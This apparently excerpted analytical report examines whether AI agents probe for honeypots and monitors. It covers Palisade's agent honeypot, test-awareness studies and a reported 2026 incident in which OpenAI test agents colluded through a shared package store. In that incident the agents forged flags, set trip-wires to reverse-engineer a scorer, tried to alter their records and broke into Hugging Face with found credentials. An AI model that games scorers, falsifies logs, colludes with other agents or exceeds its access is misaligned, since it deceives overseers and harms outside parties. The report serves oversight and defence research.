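Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI, runs a public honeypot to find AI agents among the many simple programs that attack servers. The honeypot, described in *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2025), imitates a poorly secured server and hides instructions in the text that visitors receive. Simple attack programs cannot follow such instructions, so a visitor that does counts as a "potential" AI agent. A person could follow them too but would need time to read and type, so an agent counts as "confirmed" only if it also answers quickly. Palisade's own test agents typically replied within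 1.7 seconds.

The honeypot recorded 8,130,731 attempts and 8 potential agents in about its first three months. Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, the project's public dashboard, later showed 16,629,593 interactions, 14 potential agents and 3 confirmed ones. Those counts run to December 2025, so they exclude the more capable models released since.

The 14 detections came from only seven network addresses, three of which account for ten of the detections, so there may have been fewer than 14 separate attackers. Also, if one ordinary interaction in a million passed the first check for some other reason, such as a curious person playing along, that alone would explain all 14.

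However, the honeypot misses any AI agent that ignores the hidden instructions. Reworr and Volkov also note that it covers only one kind of publicly accessible service and would miss attackers who choose better-protected targets. A more basic problem for studying probing is that an agent that suspected a trap and left would look like a simple program that could not follow the instructions. The honeypot can therefore show that some AI agents attack servers, but not how many of them test for honeypots first.

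### How OpenAI's agents studied their scorer

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking ExploitGym, a hacking test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a secret string, called a flag, as proof. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes how about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found one another and left messages in a shared store of software packages. In less than a week they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

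Within hours, the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could produce the right flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they believed that a scorer would also read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had not used the specified weakness. As METR understands it, OpenAI had no such check, so an agent could have passed just by submitting the flag.

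The imaginary check changed the agents' behavior, much as imaginary decoys had slowed the red team in its third exercise, but the agents kept cheating. They looked for ways to make a stolen flag appear legitimate, by replacing the program they had to attack, altering the record of their actions or tampering with the scorer. Many had been given tasks that were impossible by mistake, so they had no more to lose by cheating than the agent with an impossible task in Gans and Holden's model.

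The agents needed to know how the scorer worked in order to fool it, but scoring began only after an agent had finished and could no longer observe anything. Some agents therefore left behind scripts that would detect a program reading the flag and send details to the message board. METR calls these scripts trip-wires. Overseers usually set such alarms to catch agents, but here the agents set them and the overseer's program triggered them. Several agents also caused false alarms by accidentally touching their own flags, and had to apologize to the others. On July 11, one trip-wire revealed the beginning of the command that ran the scorer.

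The same search seems to have driven much of the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents were looking for code or records from earlier tests. METR examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as seeking the scorer's code, access to the scorer or other information about it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of other attempts, with many agents in both groups. These counts are approximate because METR used AI agents to classify the reasoning and did not have time to check the results in detail. These classifiers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

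### When the agent with least to lose does the probing

A trip-wire could interfere with scoring and make the agent that set it fail. The agent that first proposed the idea removed its own trip-wire minutes before finishing. It had planned a more ambitious version, but estimated that this version had less than a 5 percent chance of helping and perhaps more than a 20 percent chance of harming its task. This is an unusually clear record of an AI agent giving up a probe because it expected the probe to do more harm than good. The agent was trying to avoid an accident rather than a punishment, but a penalty for probing would rely on agents making the same kind of calculation.

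Coordinators shifted the risk to other agents. They looked for agents that had little time left or already expected to fail, and pressed them to run the dangerous experiments. One agent with plenty of time left agreed after deciding that its chances were probably close to zero anyway.

This is a problem for any penalty that falls only on the agent that probes. In the customer-records example, a perfect probe is worth 6 to one agent, and a 20 percent chance of losing 40 is enough to deter it. But if ten agents share the result of a single probe, they gain 60 between them, while the expected penalty is still 8. The penalty would have to exceed 300 to deter the group, and even that would not work if the group could choose a member that had nothing to lose. The company would do better to stop the agents from sharing what they learn.

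### A scorer is not quite a hidden monitor

A scorer that reviewed actions and failed agents for cheating would be a monitor in the broad sense. But the agents assumed it existed and tried to learn how it worked so they could fool it.

The agents showed little interest in whether anyone was watching. In the cases METR saw, those that discussed altering their records aimed to deceive the automated scorer rather than people. OpenAI's technical report on the incident similarly found little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers. The agents also wrote openly in their reasoning about cheating, apparently not expecting the scorer to read it. They acted on their beliefs about what would be checked, and at least one of those beliefs was wrong.

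The two investigations appear to differ on whether the agents altered any records. METR found false outputs in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all of them small and obvious tests of the technique. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two findings may concern different attempts or different logs. This matters because a review deters agents less if they can alter the records it relies on.

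### Alerts that did not stop the agents

OpenAI describes three alerts around the time of the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What led to the alert | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | Agents scanned for open network services | Traced the scan to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| July 5 | Heavy agent activity had made the package store unavailable | Took the store offline, rebuilt it and resumed hacking tests on July 7 |
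| July 19 | Unusual requests tested or changed access rights | Investigated, found the link to Hugging Face on July 20 and stopped the tests |

The agents in METR's investigation researched the scorer between July 8 and July 13. OpenAI describes no alert during those days, so this research does not seem to have raised an alarm at the time. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, three days before an alert led OpenAI to its own agents.

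The two earlier alerts concerned agents in previous runs of the test. By June 27, responders knew that agents were using the package store as a message board, and on July 5 they found that agents had gained administrator access to it. But the people in charge of incident response did not realize how important the communication was. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company's report shows that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

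The existing detector worked on June 27 but the test continued, so a better detector would not have helped much. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The system was not running on these tests. The claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about their plans, but OpenAI made it after learning what to look for.

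The incident also suggests caution in interpreting a detected probe by an AI agent. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22 percent) that no model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. Agents often began exploring their surroundings because they were stuck. If an agent touches a decoy, the overseer should check whether its task was possible before drawing conclusions about its aims.

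Training had encouraged the exploration. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent had to set the time on a social media post but had no ordinary way to do so. It searched its environment, found that it could gain full control of the machine, changed the time that way, and received a reward for succeeding. OpenAI also found that the model behind most of the attack probed systems outside its tasks increasingly often during part of its training. A penalty for probing would have to outweigh such rewards unless the developer removed them.

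### Models that recognize tests

An AI model may not need to probe if it can tell from its instructions and surroundings that somebody is testing it. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that the share of cases in which a model wrote that it was being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 percent during one OpenAI training run. They also found that models acted covertly less often when they believed they were in a test, which is evidence that recognizing a test affects their behavior.

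These percentages cover only what the model wrote without being asked. In 2025, Needham and colleagues instead asked models to judge whether a conversation or task record came from a test or from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. If the model's ratings of tests and real use followed bell curves of equal width, it could identify each correctly about 75 percent of the time, slightly above the 73 percent at which passive inference becomes worthwhile in the customer-records example.

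Asking a model the question may lead it to notice clues it would otherwise ignore, so the second measure probably overstates what models infer during ordinary work. The first measure probably understates it, because a model can recognize a test without writing that it has. Developers have since replaced the models tested, so neither measure gives a rate for the models in use in late 2026.

A model may also recognize a test without knowing whether a monitor is running. Companies may monitor real work too, so a model that correctly decides it is not in a test could still be caught. But if it believes that overseers pay close attention only during tests, it may take a lack of test-like details as a sign that it can misbehave safely. Some models can also infer a monitor's presence from the side effects of its interventions, though Jalilifard, Raimundo and Rocha (2026), in *Opening the Box Changes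 the Cat*, found that this was rare.

A penalty for probing does not affect any of this. A developer could penalize the model for writing that it suspects a test, but the model might then keep suspecting without writing it, and the developer would lose one of the few signs that the model had noticed. It would be safer to make tests look more like real work, or to monitor tests and real work in the same way, so that a model that recognized a test would learn less about its chance of being caught.

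### Decoys at AI developers

OpenAI's list of changes after the Hugging Face incident includes decoys, which it calls "deception-based tripwires", among the new ways of detecting problems in its research systems. In the list, OpenAI does not say what the tripwires look like, where they are or whether its models will know about them. It presents them as a way to detect more problems, not to deter agents from probing.

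Thinkst's *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) adds that deception was one of the few defenses OpenAI recommended in its August talk at the Black Hat security conference. This is a second-hand account from a company that sells decoys. Thinkst has also released a decoy that offers to help visiting AI agents, asks them about themselves and sends an alert when they respond. One agent gave it a made-up identifying key, so the answers can reveal that an agent is present but can't reliably identify it.

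On July 10, an OpenAI agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that they worked and passed them to the other agents. If one had been a canary token, an ordinary kind of decoy, it would probably have raised an alert the day before the first break-in. As at Grafana, though, the agent was checking whether the credentials worked, not looking for a monitor.

As of October 2026, there seems to be no publicly documented case of a decoy catching an AI agent that deliberately tested for a monitor outside an experiment. This is only weak evidence that agents do not test for monitors, because few decoys imitate signs of oversight and a check that triggers no alert leaves nothing to report.
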